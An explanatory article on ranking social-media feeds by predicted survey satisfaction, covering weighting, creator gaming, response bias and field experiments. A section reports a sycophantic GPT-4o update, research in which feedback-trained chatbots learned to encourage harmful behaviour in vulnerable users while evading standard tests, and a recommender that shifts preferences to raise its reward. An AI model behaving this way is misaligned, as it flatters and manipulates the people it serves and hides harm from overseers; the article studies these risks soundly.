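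Random errors in the answers have the opposite effect and make the model look worse than it is. If half of the variance in answers came from careless taps and other noise, a gain of 0.31 standard deviations in the answers would be a gain of 0.44 standard deviations in the underlying satisfaction. The bell curve is also only an approximation, and where most answers are 4 or 5 out of 5, there is less room at the top than a bell curve would have.

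### What engagement predictions leave out

A model whose only inputs are engagement predictions gives the same score to any two videos with the same predictions. Suppose a gossip clip and a science clip each have a 10 percent chance of a like and an expected watch time of 40 seconds, but viewers report being more satisfied with the science clip. The model would score the two clips equally no matter how many survey answers it was trained on. If a model's inputs can explain at most 10 percent of the variation in answers, its correlation with the answers cannot exceed the square root of 0.10, or about 0.32.

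Google's data suggest that this is a real constraint. In the reward-shaping study, Christakopoulou and colleagues examined more than two million interactions that had survey answers. Items with higher ratings had a higher median completion ratio, the share of the item that people got through. But the ratios varied widely among items with the same rating, and people who had finished the same share of an item often differed in how satisfied they were.

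Engagement predictions can still contain information that an engagement ranker does not use. A high predicted chance of a click combined with a short predicted watch time may indicate a misleading thumbnail, and a model trained on survey answers can learn to penalize that combination. But a model needs information about the content to distinguish the gossip from the science, which is presumably one reason Meta added features describing it. EASQ's low-rank component also takes the features of the viewer and the video directly as input, so it could learn the difference if enough people had answered questions about similar clips.

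### Testing a model with the survey that trained it

Meta and Kuaishou each evaluated their models partly with the survey question that had supplied the training labels. This is partly circular, but the answers in a live test are new and come from randomly assigned groups, so an improvement is evidence that the model learned something that holds beyond its training data.

However, the test cannot reveal a fault in the question. If viewers of a clip that promises a surprise tend to tap "satisfied" before the clip disappoints them, EASQ will learn to recommend such clips, more viewers will tap "satisfied", and the test result will look like a success.

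A model that predicts survey answers faces a stronger test when it is checked against a question it was not trained on. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 Facebook analysis in which the company changed a model that predicts dislikes, using signals such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post. Favourable answers rose by 3.3 percent on the "worth your time" question and by 3.9 percent on whether posts helped people understand political issues. The model had not been trained to predict those answers. Meta could similarly test its interest-match model with the "worth your time" question, which the company already uses.

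### Whose answers the models get wrong

Several platforms at the workshop found that the accuracy of a model's predictions varied between users and between kinds of content, such as cats and politics. They thought they might need to collect more answers where the predictions were poor.

An accurate overall average can hide large errors of this kind. TikTok's weighted model overestimated complaints about sexual content by only 2 percent overall. But it underestimated complaints by 46 percent in the quarter of cases where people were least likely to answer a survey, and overestimated them by 25 percent in the next quarter. People in the first of these quarters would see more sexual content than their own answers would justify.

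Predicting answers also works less well for people with short histories. Zhang and colleagues found that SAQRec improved click predictions more for moderately and very active users than for the least active ones, and Meta lists people with sparse histories as a group it still needs to serve better. Yet Bakhshi and colleagues found that surveys can add the most information about these people. A platform could therefore send more of its questions to newcomers, as long as it corrected for this when calculating averages.

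### Language models as stand-ins for respondents

Language models might help when survey answers are sparse, because they have learned a great deal about people and topics before seeing any survey data. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (November 2026) describes a language model trained to interpret what people did after reading an AI-generated search summary and then predict their rating from one to five. In one example, a person searched for conference poster layouts, spent 42.6 seconds on the summary and then searched again. One version of the model took the long reading time as a sign that the summary was comprehensive, but the person had complained that it was too verbose. The full version's interpretation was closer to the complaint, and its predicted ratings were also more accurate.

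Scores from some other systems would only repeat the behavioural data. *Beyond Action Imitation* (2026) describes a simulated user, designed for testing online advertising, that gives a satisfaction score from 1 to 4. Its instructions require the score to agree with the simulated action, so a click normally means at least 3, and any exception needs an explanation. Scores produced under this rule cannot show how often people click on things that disappoint them.

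Language models also predict a person's answers better when given many of that person's other answers. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, gave three models some of each respondent's answers to surveys about automated and light electric vehicles and had them predict the rest. The models were mostly more accurate than a simple method that reused the answer to the most similarly worded question. But their accuracy fell as they were given fewer answers, in one survey to the level of the simple method. *Aplaud* (2026), which adapts a language model to individual respondents, likewise relies on datasets in which everyone has answered the same questions. A feed provides far less data per user, since most users have answered at most a handful of questions, each about a different video.

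A more modest use of a language model is to describe people's interests, so that another model can use the descriptions to predict their satisfaction. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) reports a study in which users of a video platform compared interest profiles written by a language model with lists of topics from an existing database. Of these users, 57 percent rated the written profiles better and another 20 percent rated the two equally. Users commonly complained that the written profiles missed main interests, included outdated ones or read too much into occasional viewing. Even a good description of what someone watches does not establish how satisfied they were with it.

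## Setting the weight in ranking and watching for gaming

Once a platform can predict survey answers, it has to decide how much weight to give them relative to likes, comments and watch time. If the weight is too small, the surveys barely affect the ranking, but too large a weight fills the feed with videos whose ratings the model overestimates and gives creators more reason to seek high ratings in ways that don't benefit viewers.

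### Sums, products and cut-offs

The usual method is to add predicted satisfaction to the value formula as another term. A platform can also multiply a video's engagement score by its predicted chance of satisfying the viewer, or remove every video whose chance is below a set minimum and rank the rest by engagement. In this invented example, each method puts a different video first.

| | Engagement score | P(satisfied) | Sum, with a weight of 5 | Product |
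|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank | 10 | 0.2 | 11 | 2.0 |
| Recipe | 7 | 0.6 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Interview | 3 | 0.9 | 7.5 | 2.7 |

The prank ranks first under the sum, and the recipe ranks first under the product. A cut-off at 0.7 leaves only the interview. In a sum, high engagement can make up for low satisfaction, and the recipe overtakes the prank only when the weight exceeds 7.5.

Multiplying the engagement score by predicted satisfaction penalizes unsatisfying videos more heavily, but it can rank videos in the wrong order when engagement scores can be negative. If two videos each score −2 because people are likely to report them, multiplying by 0.9 gives −1.8 and multiplying by 0.2 gives −0.4, so the less satisfying one ranks higher. A cut-off at 0.7 would treat 0.69 and 0.71 as very different, and the bonus in Meta's rule for its return question has the same drawback.

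Some platforms now use a neural network to combine predictions. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers first wrote sums and products by hand, then used algorithms to search for good weights, and later trained networks that take in all the predictions and output a ranking. The network in *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) raised time spent in the Kuaishou app by 1.39 percent. Such a network has no single satisfaction weight for engineers to adjust, so they have to change its training instead, as with Kuaishou's EASQ.

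### Using surveys to weight likes and comments

Surveys can also affect a ranking that doesn't use predicted survey answers. Facebook, for example, used surveys to set the weights on likes, comments and shares. If people said that 70 percent of the posts they commented on were worth their time, but only 55 percent of the posts they liked, the company could raise the weight on comments. This takes far fewer answers than training a satisfaction model.

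The weakness of this approach is that an action may stop indicating value once the platform rewards it. Suppose most comments are congratulations between friends when the company runs its survey. After the company raises the weight on comments, posts that start arguments rank higher, and a comment no longer indicates that anyone valued the post.

*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) describes a problem of this kind at Facebook. The company gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of an ordinary like, and its own evidence showed that the extra weight on angry reactions had increased the amount of false, toxic and low-quality material.

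Milli and colleagues also worked out how a platform should set its weights if it wants the more valuable of two items to rank first as often as possible. They call a signal value-faithful if people give it more often to the more valuable item. If the prediction errors for different signals are independent, the best weights are proportional to

value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction errors

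Suppose survey answers have a value-faithfulness of 0.6 and watch time only 0.3, but the variance is 4 for predicted answers and 1 for predicted watch time. Dividing faithfulness by variance gives weights of 0.15 and 0.30, so the survey term should get half the weight of watch time even though it is twice as faithful. If more survey answers reduced its variance to 1, it should get twice the weight of watch time. But many satisfaction models take engagement predictions as inputs, so the errors in the two predictions are not independent and this formula no longer applies.

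The researchers tested the formula on 2017 data about links shared on Facebook. It produced more value than Facebook's own weights or weights that ignored noise, and the top links contained less misinformation. But no users saw these rankings, and the researchers defined value by how strongly each reaction correlated with the "love" reaction. They suggest that a platform could measure value with surveys instead.

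### YouTube's valued watch time

YouTube combines ratings with viewing time in a measure it calls valued watch time. As YouTube explained in 2021, time spent on a video counts only if the viewer rates the video four or five stars, and a model predicts the ratings of people who were not surveyed. The company has not published a formula and says that it does not follow a set one. A simple version, written here for illustration, would be

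expected valued watch time = expected minutes × P(four or five stars)

A video that a viewer would watch for 20 minutes, with a 0.3 chance of rating it highly, scores 6 (20 × 0.3). A video that the viewer would watch for 8 minutes, with a 0.9 chance of a high rating, scores 7.2 (8 × 0.9) and ranks first. Ranking by watch time alone would reverse the order.

Multiplying the two averages is correct only if viewing time and rating are unrelated. Suppose the 30 percent of viewers who love the first video watch it for 48 minutes and the other 70 percent leave after 8. The average is still 20 minutes, but the expected valued watch time is 0.3 × 48 = 14.4, so the longer video should rank first after all. A platform therefore needs to predict watch time among viewers who would rate the video highly.

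Valued watch time accounts for length, which a one-tap satisfaction rate ignores, but it still rewards some padding. If a creator stretches the 8-minute video to 12 minutes and the chance of a high rating drops from 0.9 to 0.7, the score rises from 7.2 to 8.4. The measure also counts time on low-rated videos as zero rather than as a loss, so an hour of one-star videos scores no worse than an hour away from YouTube.

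### How much a survey term counts

The weights in a value formula set how much of one outcome a company will trade for another. If a satisfied answer has a weight of 2 and a minute of watching has a weight of 0.5, the company would give up four minutes of watch time for one more satisfied answer. Milli and colleagues report that employees typically choose weights using live experiments, surveys and their own judgement.

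Facebook decided how strongly to demote posts that people were likely to call "bad for the world" based partly on the effect on usage. The first version of the change reduced how often people opened the app. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that the team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce usage, and the company approved it. A Facebook spokesman told the reporters that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

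Outsiders can rarely tell how much weight platforms give survey predictions. YouTube's *Recommendations* page lists satisfaction surveys as a signal but gives no weights. A public list from Meta sorts the main predictions behind the Facebook feed into three groups by how well they indicate that a post will be valuable. The chance that someone will find a post worth their time is in the second group, and the company says it tends to use the first group most. For posts from accounts a person does not follow, Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists predictions of viewing time, shares and screenshots, among others, but none of survey answers. The listed prediction closest to a stated preference is the chance that a person will click "Show more".

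A published weight can mislead because a term's effect on the ranking also depends on how much its prediction varies across the candidates. If predicted satisfaction has a weight of 10 but varies only from 0.70 to 0.75, it can change the gap between two videos' scores by at most half a point. Watch time with a weight of 1 can change the gap by five points if predictions range from zero to five minutes. It would be more informative for a platform to publish how often removing the survey term would change the top item in a feed.

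### Picking the model's mistakes

Giving more weight to predicted satisfaction also gives more weight to the errors in the predictions. Suppose 500 candidate videos would each satisfy 60 percent of viewers, and the model's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest prediction would be about 90 percent. A platform that picked that video would expect it to satisfy 90 percent of viewers, but it would satisfy 60 percent. With only ten candidates, the highest prediction would be about 75 percent.

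When the weight is small, such errors mostly change the order of videos that score about equally on the other signals, but a large weight can let them raise a video that doesn't score well on any other signal. Errors tend to be greatest for unusual videos and new uploads, because the model has little data on them, so a large weight can fill the top of the feed with these videos.

Engineers can reduce the problem by moving extreme predictions towards the average. If the real differences between videos were as large as the errors, the best estimate for a video with a prediction of 90 percent would be 75 percent, halfway back to the average of 60. But engineers can estimate the size of the errors only from videos that people have already seen and rated, so the correction may be too small for the different videos that a new weight causes the system to recommend.

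### How creators respond

Creators adapt to what a platform rewards. According to leaked Facebook documents that Milli and colleagues quote, political parties in Europe felt that an algorithm change had forced them to post more negatively, which then led them to more extreme policy positions.

Rewarding satisfaction gives creators a better target than rewarding clicks. YouTube tells them it judges videos by appeal, engagement and satisfaction, and advises them to make sure the opening meets the expectations set by the title and thumbnail. A creator who follows that advice will probably make better videos. But creators can also earn good ratings by flattering their audience, asking fans for five stars, or making videos only for people who already like them. On Kuaishou, where the survey question can appear after seven seconds, they could put their best material at the start.

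Other creators might game the satisfaction model rather than the viewers. If the model learns that people like calm tutorials with diagrams, creators can copy the style without teaching anything, and their videos will get high predictions until enough disappointed viewers have answered surveys. Surveying a random sample of viewers and keeping the answers private helps, because creators then can't easily tell which tricks work.

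In the model by Milli and colleagues, two creators compete for one viewer, and each puts effort into manipulating a signal in proportion to the signal's weight divided by the cost of manipulating it. Both creators have the same costs, so their efforts cancel out. The better item ranks first as often as it would without manipulation, and the only loss is the wasted effort. Real creators' costs differ, however. A gossip channel probably risks less by exaggerating a headline than a hospital does, since the hospital has a reputation for accuracy to lose.

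### Influence on the person who answers

A ranking system can also get better survey answers by changing the people who give them. It might show a cheerful clip just before a question appears, encourage a taste for the kind of video that is easiest to supply, or get people used to a poor feed so that an average video seems good. This can happen without any plan by the system, because training favours whatever has led to good answers in the past, and the answers don't record why a person was satisfied.

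*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. He scores the first one the system shows him at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If the system leaves him alone, the score is 0. Two showings add up to 0, three to +100 and ten to +800. A system that maximizes the total of Bob's scores over three or more steps will therefore convert him, although he originally wanted never to see conspiracy theories.

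Carroll and colleagues apply this argument to recommenders that maximize engagement over time, but it holds equally for surveys. If the platform had asked Bob about every video, he would have given nine favourable answers out of ten, all of them sincere.

Looking only one step ahead would protect Bob, because the first showing scores −100. But it would also favor clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. It is also hard to decide which version of Bob should do the scoring. If his original preferences always count, a person who starts as a conspiracy theorist stays one. If only his final preferences count, the system has even more incentive to change him. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules, the strictest of which allows only actions that every possible version of Bob would prefer to being left alone. In his case, that means doing nothing. They found that each rule either encouraged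 unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical.

Most value formulas score one item at a time and do not plan ahead. Google's recommender gives each recommendation some credit for what the person watches afterwards, so it is closer to the system in the example. A company can also introduce a longer horizon by accident if it tests many ranking systems for several months and keeps the one whose users give the best answers at the end.

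### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI added user ratings to the training for an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, and the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began to roll it back three days later.

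Training rewards a chatbot for responses that score well on a weighted mix of signals. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each of the other changes had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so the case does not show that the ratings alone caused the problem.

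OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. In its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

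A platform could easily make the same mistake with a feed. Adding a term to a value formula reduces the relative influence of every other term, including penalties for misinformation or abuse. If the company then judges the new ranking mainly by user ratings, the ranking is likely to score well because it was also trained on user ratings.

A chatbot, however, can write new flattery in reply to each message, while a feed can only choose from existing videos. A video also has to suit many viewers, and few viewers will find one that supports their particular plan to quit a job. The closest equivalent in a feed is probably a run of videos that confirm what the viewer already believes. A shift toward such videos could take longer to develop than flattery did in ChatGPT, but it might be harder to notice, because each video would look normal on its own.

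The harm could also be confined to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In conversations resembling therapy, some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2 percent of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognize them from cues in their background information and encouraged the harmful behaviour, while behaving well with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect this.

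These users were artificial and designed to be exploitable. But a feed already selects different videos for different people, so it would not have to learn to target particular users. And if the share of satisfied answers rose from 50 to 90 percent among the most vulnerable 2 percent of users, the overall share would rise by 0.8 percentage points, which most companies would consider a success.

### Warning signs and defences

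A platform can look for several patterns as it raises the weight on predicted satisfaction.

| Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Predictions exceed actual answers for the videos ranked highest | The ranking is picking the model's errors |
| Predictions exceed actual answers for new uploads, but not for older videos | Creators are copying features that the model rewards |
| Answers improve on the question used in training, but not on other questions | Videos earn good answers without improving the experience |
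| People give higher ratings to the same randomly chosen videos than a comparison group does | The feed has changed their mood, tastes or standards |
| Most of the improvement comes from a small group of users | The system is exploiting people who are easy to please |

YouTube keeps some survey answers out of training so that it can compare them with the model's predictions. This comparison can reveal the first two patterns in the table but not the third, because the withheld answers are to the same question as the training answers.

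To detect gaming, a platform needs a held-out question, which it never uses to train a model or set a weight. If it trains on "Are you satisfied with this video?", it could ask a separate random sample of users in the evening whether they regretted any of their viewing. Shao and colleagues did something similar at Kuaishou, training their ranking method only on predictions of behaviour and using the satisfaction questionnaire as a check, which showed better agreement than before. A held-out question also loses its independence if the company uses it to choose among many versions of the ranking, so it's worth keeping another in reserve.

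The platform can also cap the bonus a video gets from its prediction. If the bonus stops rising at a predicted chance of 0.80, a video at 0.99 gains nothing extra, so extreme errors do less damage. If the platform raises the weight in small steps and collects new survey answers after each one, the model can learn about the videos that the previous step moved up the ranking.

Changes in taste are harder to guard against. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting them before a new ranking system goes live. The method learns from past behaviour how people's tastes respond to what they see, then simulates their tastes under the new system and under random recommendations. If a video is worth 8 to a person with the tastes the new system would produce, but only 3 with the tastes random recommendations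 would produce, the method penalizes the system based on the difference of 5.

In their simulations, recommenders trained to maximize long-term engagement pushed users' tastes towards a single point. Recommenders trained to maximize engagement only one step ahead did this less. A recommender trained with the penalty largely avoided the problem and still produced engagement. The researchers noted that nobody had measured how much unwanted influence occurs on real platforms. The penalty would also discourage some good changes, since a person who came to love chess through a feed might never have done so from random videos.

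OpenAI responded by changing how it decides on releases. It added tests for sycophancy and committed to holding back a model when testers have serious concerns about its behaviour, even if user ratings look good.

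## Testing whether users end up better off

A new ranking can improve people's answers about individual videos without improving their opinion of the app, and it can improve both without improving their lives. A company has to measure these three outcomes separately. Item-level surveys measure what people think of the videos, and questions about the platform measure what they think of the app. Measuring whether their lives improve requires questions about mood, anxiety or sleep that do not mention the platform.

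Suppose a better feed makes a person's hour of scrolling one point more pleasant on a scale from −10 to +10. If they are awake for 16 hours and nothing else changes, their average for the day rises by only about 0.06 points. The effect could be larger if the feed also changed the other 15 hours, for example by keeping them up late or causing a quarrel with a relative. Survey answers about videos do not capture such effects.

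### When the new ranking changes who answers

Companies test a new ranking by randomly assigning users to either the old ranking or the new one. This makes the two groups alike overall, but the people who answer a survey may still differ between groups. In *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019) analyzed the consequences of this problem at Google.

Suppose there are two groups of 10,000 people, each half heavy users and half light users. In both groups, 80 percent of heavy users and 40 percent of light users are satisfied. The new ranking doesn't change anyone's satisfaction, but it makes heavy users more likely to answer the survey and light users less likely.

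| | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users who answer | 100 of 5,000 | 150 of 5,000 |
| Light users who answer | 100 of 5,000 | 50 of 5,000 |
| "Satisfied" answers | 120 of 200 (60%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Users who are satisfied | 60% | 60% |

The survey shows a ten-point gain that does not exist. The response rate is 2 percent in both groups, so comparing response rates would not reveal the problem. Something like this could easily happen at Kuaishou, since a new ranking can change who watches long enough to be asked the question.

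In this example, the company could calculate satisfaction separately for heavy and light users and then average the two, which gives 60 percent for both rankings. With many traits, it needs a statistical model. Yildiz and colleagues tested several such models in 5,000 simulated experiments with 10,000 users each. The simulated treatment had no effect on satisfaction, but it raised the response rate from 9 to 15 percent and changed the mix of respondents. Simply comparing the answers gave a false gain of about seven points.

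The table gives the errors, in percentage points, of that comparison and of five corrections. The bias is the average error over all the experiments, and the typical error is the size of the error in the median experiment. In the last two columns, the model had only imperfect proxies for the traits that mattered.

| Method | Bias | Typical error | Bias, imperfect traits | Typical error, imperfect traits |
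|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| *Effect on all users* | | | | |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Predicting everyone's answer from their traits | 0.1 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 10 |
| Adversarial balancing | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| *Effect on those who answered under the new ranking* | | | | |
| Regression with the traits as controls | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
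| Entropy balancing | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

Adversarial balancing reweights the respondents until a classifier cannot reliably distinguish them from the whole group. Entropy balancing reweights the respondents under the old ranking until their average traits match those of respondents under the new one.

Predicting everyone's answer had almost no bias when the model had the right traits, but a company runs each test once, and a single estimate from this method was typically off by six points. The last two methods did much better because they estimate only the effect on people who answered under the new ranking, which is easier than also estimating the effect on the large majority who never answer. An ordinary regression did almost as well as entropy balancing, so a company has little reason to start with a more complex method. For this narrower estimate, it should use traits that the new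 ranking cannot have changed, such as each person's activity in the month before the test.

Like the corrections for a single survey, all of these methods fail if satisfaction affects who answers, for example if people respond because the new ranking annoys them. It is safer to recruit a paid panel first and then assign its members to the rankings, so that nearly everyone in each group answers.

### How many answers a test needs

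Even without bias, small effects take a great many answers to detect. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (80 percent power) while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The true effect then has to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference between the two groups. If d is the effect in standard deviations and n is the number of respondents in each group, that standard error is √(2/n), so

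n = 2 × (2.8/d)², or roughly 16/d².

| Effect, in standard deviations | Respondents per group | People to ask per group, at a 2% response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 700 | 36,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 320,000 |
| 0.01 | 160,000 | 8 million |

An effect of 0.05 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. According to Cunningham and colleagues, even significant ranking changes have typically moved broad measures such as well-being by less than that over six weeks. A realistic test would therefore fall near the bottom of the table, which means surveying 16 million people across the two groups.

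Asking the same people before and after the change reduces the number of respondents needed. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first reduces the number from 160,000 to about 82,000 per group.

A larger sample does not reduce bias. In the example above, the false gain of ten points was about 20 times as large as an effect of 0.01 standard deviations.

An average effect of 0.01 may also come from an effect of 0.1 on a tenth of users and none on the rest. Several platforms told the workshop that they often see large differences between countries, age groups, and frequent and occasional users. If a company knows in advance which tenth to look at, it needs to survey only 1,600 of those users per group. If it searches dozens of subgroups afterwards, some will show an effect by chance.

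### Twitter's ranking against what users said they wanted

The first of the three outcomes is the easiest to study from outside a company. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed for 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page to keep the person from reading them yet. The researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the roughly twenty tweets in random order.

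For each tweet, they reported how the author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If they considered it political, they also rated how far left or right it was, whether it expressed hostility towards their political opponents, and how it made them feel about each side. These are the main differences between the two feeds, in standard deviations:

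| | Engagement ranking compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Anxiety felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Sadness felt by readers | +0.09 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |

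People slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking chose, but among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets that the engagement ranking chose were also much angrier. The effect on experienced utility is less clear, because the engagement ranking made readers happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. To say whether that was a net loss, one has to decide how much happiness makes up for a given amount of anger.

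Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader didn't want to see them, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than those in the engagement ranking, and readers' reactions showed the same differences. The tweets were also less partisan and less hostile.

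But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents. Readers saw less hostility towards their own side and about as much as before towards the other. Their feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those under the engagement ranking. A feed built on what people ask for might therefore disappoint someone who wants less political hostility. In an earlier study of Facebook, by contrast, ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own group when the groups were racial or religious.

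The researchers avoided much of the problem by breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side. Hostile content fell sharply, and readers did not see more tweets from their own side. Ties are common when there are only three possible answers, so a platform could do this without overriding anyone's stated preferences.

The simulation shows what happens when a ranking uses people's actual answers. A deployed satisfaction model can predict those answers only roughly, so its feed would differ less from the engagement feed. The simulation also drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement ranking. People might welcome civil posts from their opponents, but such a small pool may have contained few of them. Nobody scrolled through the simulated feed, so the study can't show how people would have felt after using it for an evening or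 a month.

### Facebook's tests of satisfaction and well-being

Most of what outsiders know about the other two outcomes on real platforms comes from Facebook documents that are several years old. In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to promote what it called meaningful social interactions. It kept a group of users, known as a holdout, on the old ranking for comparison. Cunningham and colleagues report that the new ranking led to a 0.5 percent increase in the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating.

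The reported increase of 0.5 percent is tiny. If a fifth of users had given the top rating before, the share would rise from 20 to 20.1 percent, and detecting that change reliably would take about 2.6 million respondents per group. If the figure instead means half a percentage point, about 100,000 per group would be enough. The workshop paper gives neither the original share nor the sample size, so it is hard to judge how reliable the result is.

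Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people to compare users of the new ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. If all 100,000 answered and half were in each group, the survey had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.018 standard deviations. Holdout groups are usually small, and if this one had only 5,000 people, the effect would have to be 0.041 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. The survey is good evidence against a large effect on well-being, but it could have missed a small one.

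Similarly, a 2019 document describes non-significant or barely significant effects on people's satisfaction with the News Feed, and one from 2020 called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions." Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 percent but did not affect well-being.

None of these changes ranked the feed mainly by predicted survey answers, so the tests are better evidence about how hard it is to affect well-being by changing a feed than about satisfaction models.

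At the workshop, one platform summed up its experience as "a narrow scope works." For example, a company can reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers and see the result in a survey about unwanted messages. Another platform suggested asking users about whole sessions, since those answers should respond more readily to changes to the product than answers about general well-being, and still cover more than one post.

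### Five alternative rankings over six months

Researchers outside the companies have since run a longer test. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed the feeds of American users of Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025, a period that included a presidential election. They did so with a browser extension, which worked only on desktop computers. Their sample consisted of 9,386 people, 2,729 of whom kept the platforms' own rankings. The others each got one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers:

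- One moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- One did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- One replaced some political posts with posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
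- One added news from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

Across the five rankings, users' dislike of the other party relative to their own fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between their feelings about the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points from an average of around 40. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes.

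People's reports about the platforms got slightly worse, with an index of their survey answers falling by 0.038 standard deviations. The surveys asked whether in the past two weeks they had experienced a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively or seen content that was bad for the world. The two rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the team had too little opportunity to test the rankings on users beforehand, or that more news about the other side is depressing. Some rankings also replaced posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow.

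Well-being did not change measurably. The researchers asked how often in the past two weeks people had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. The estimated effect was −0.003 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.040 to 0.034. This interval makes a large effect unlikely, but the study could not have detected an effect of 0.01 standard deviations.

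Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. Stray and colleagues checked whether the rankings affected who completed the surveys, which is the right test for the bias that Yildiz and colleagues describe. They found no sign of an effect, either overall or among people with different traits. They also put a question in people's feeds each week, such as whether reading the platform that day had made them angry, sad or disgusted. The answers showed no significant effects, possibly because few people responded.

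The effects might be larger if a platform adopted one of these rankings, because the extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Creators also had no reason to adapt to rankings that so few people used, and participants' friends kept posting as before.

None of the five rankings learned from users' own survey answers. The one based on approval from both parties comes closest because it uses a judgement of value, but a language model made that judgement. The experiment still matters for satisfaction models because it found less polarization alongside a slight decline in people's reported experience. A company would have had to measure both outcomes to see this tradeoff, and would have rejected the rankings if it had measured only user experience.

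### When hiding toxic posts made people feel worse

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), a University of Warwick working paper by some of the same researchers, found a larger and more surprising effect. In the experiment, an extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. It hid those that a classifier predicted at least a third of human raters would call toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to make someone leave a conversation. In the comparison group, some people saw everything, and for others the extension hid a similar share of posts at random.

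Among the 664 people in the main analysis, hiding toxic content raised an index of anxiety and depression symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding posts at random had no detectable effect, so the increase seems to have come from removing toxic content in particular. Symptoms were still higher in a follow-up survey after twelve weeks.

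The researchers attribute the harm mainly to loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Rude posts often come from friends or political allies, and hiding them also hides what those people are talking about. Consistent with this, the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where communities form around topics. Participants also thought less well of their own moral qualities relative to others', so toxic posts may help people think well of themselves by comparison.

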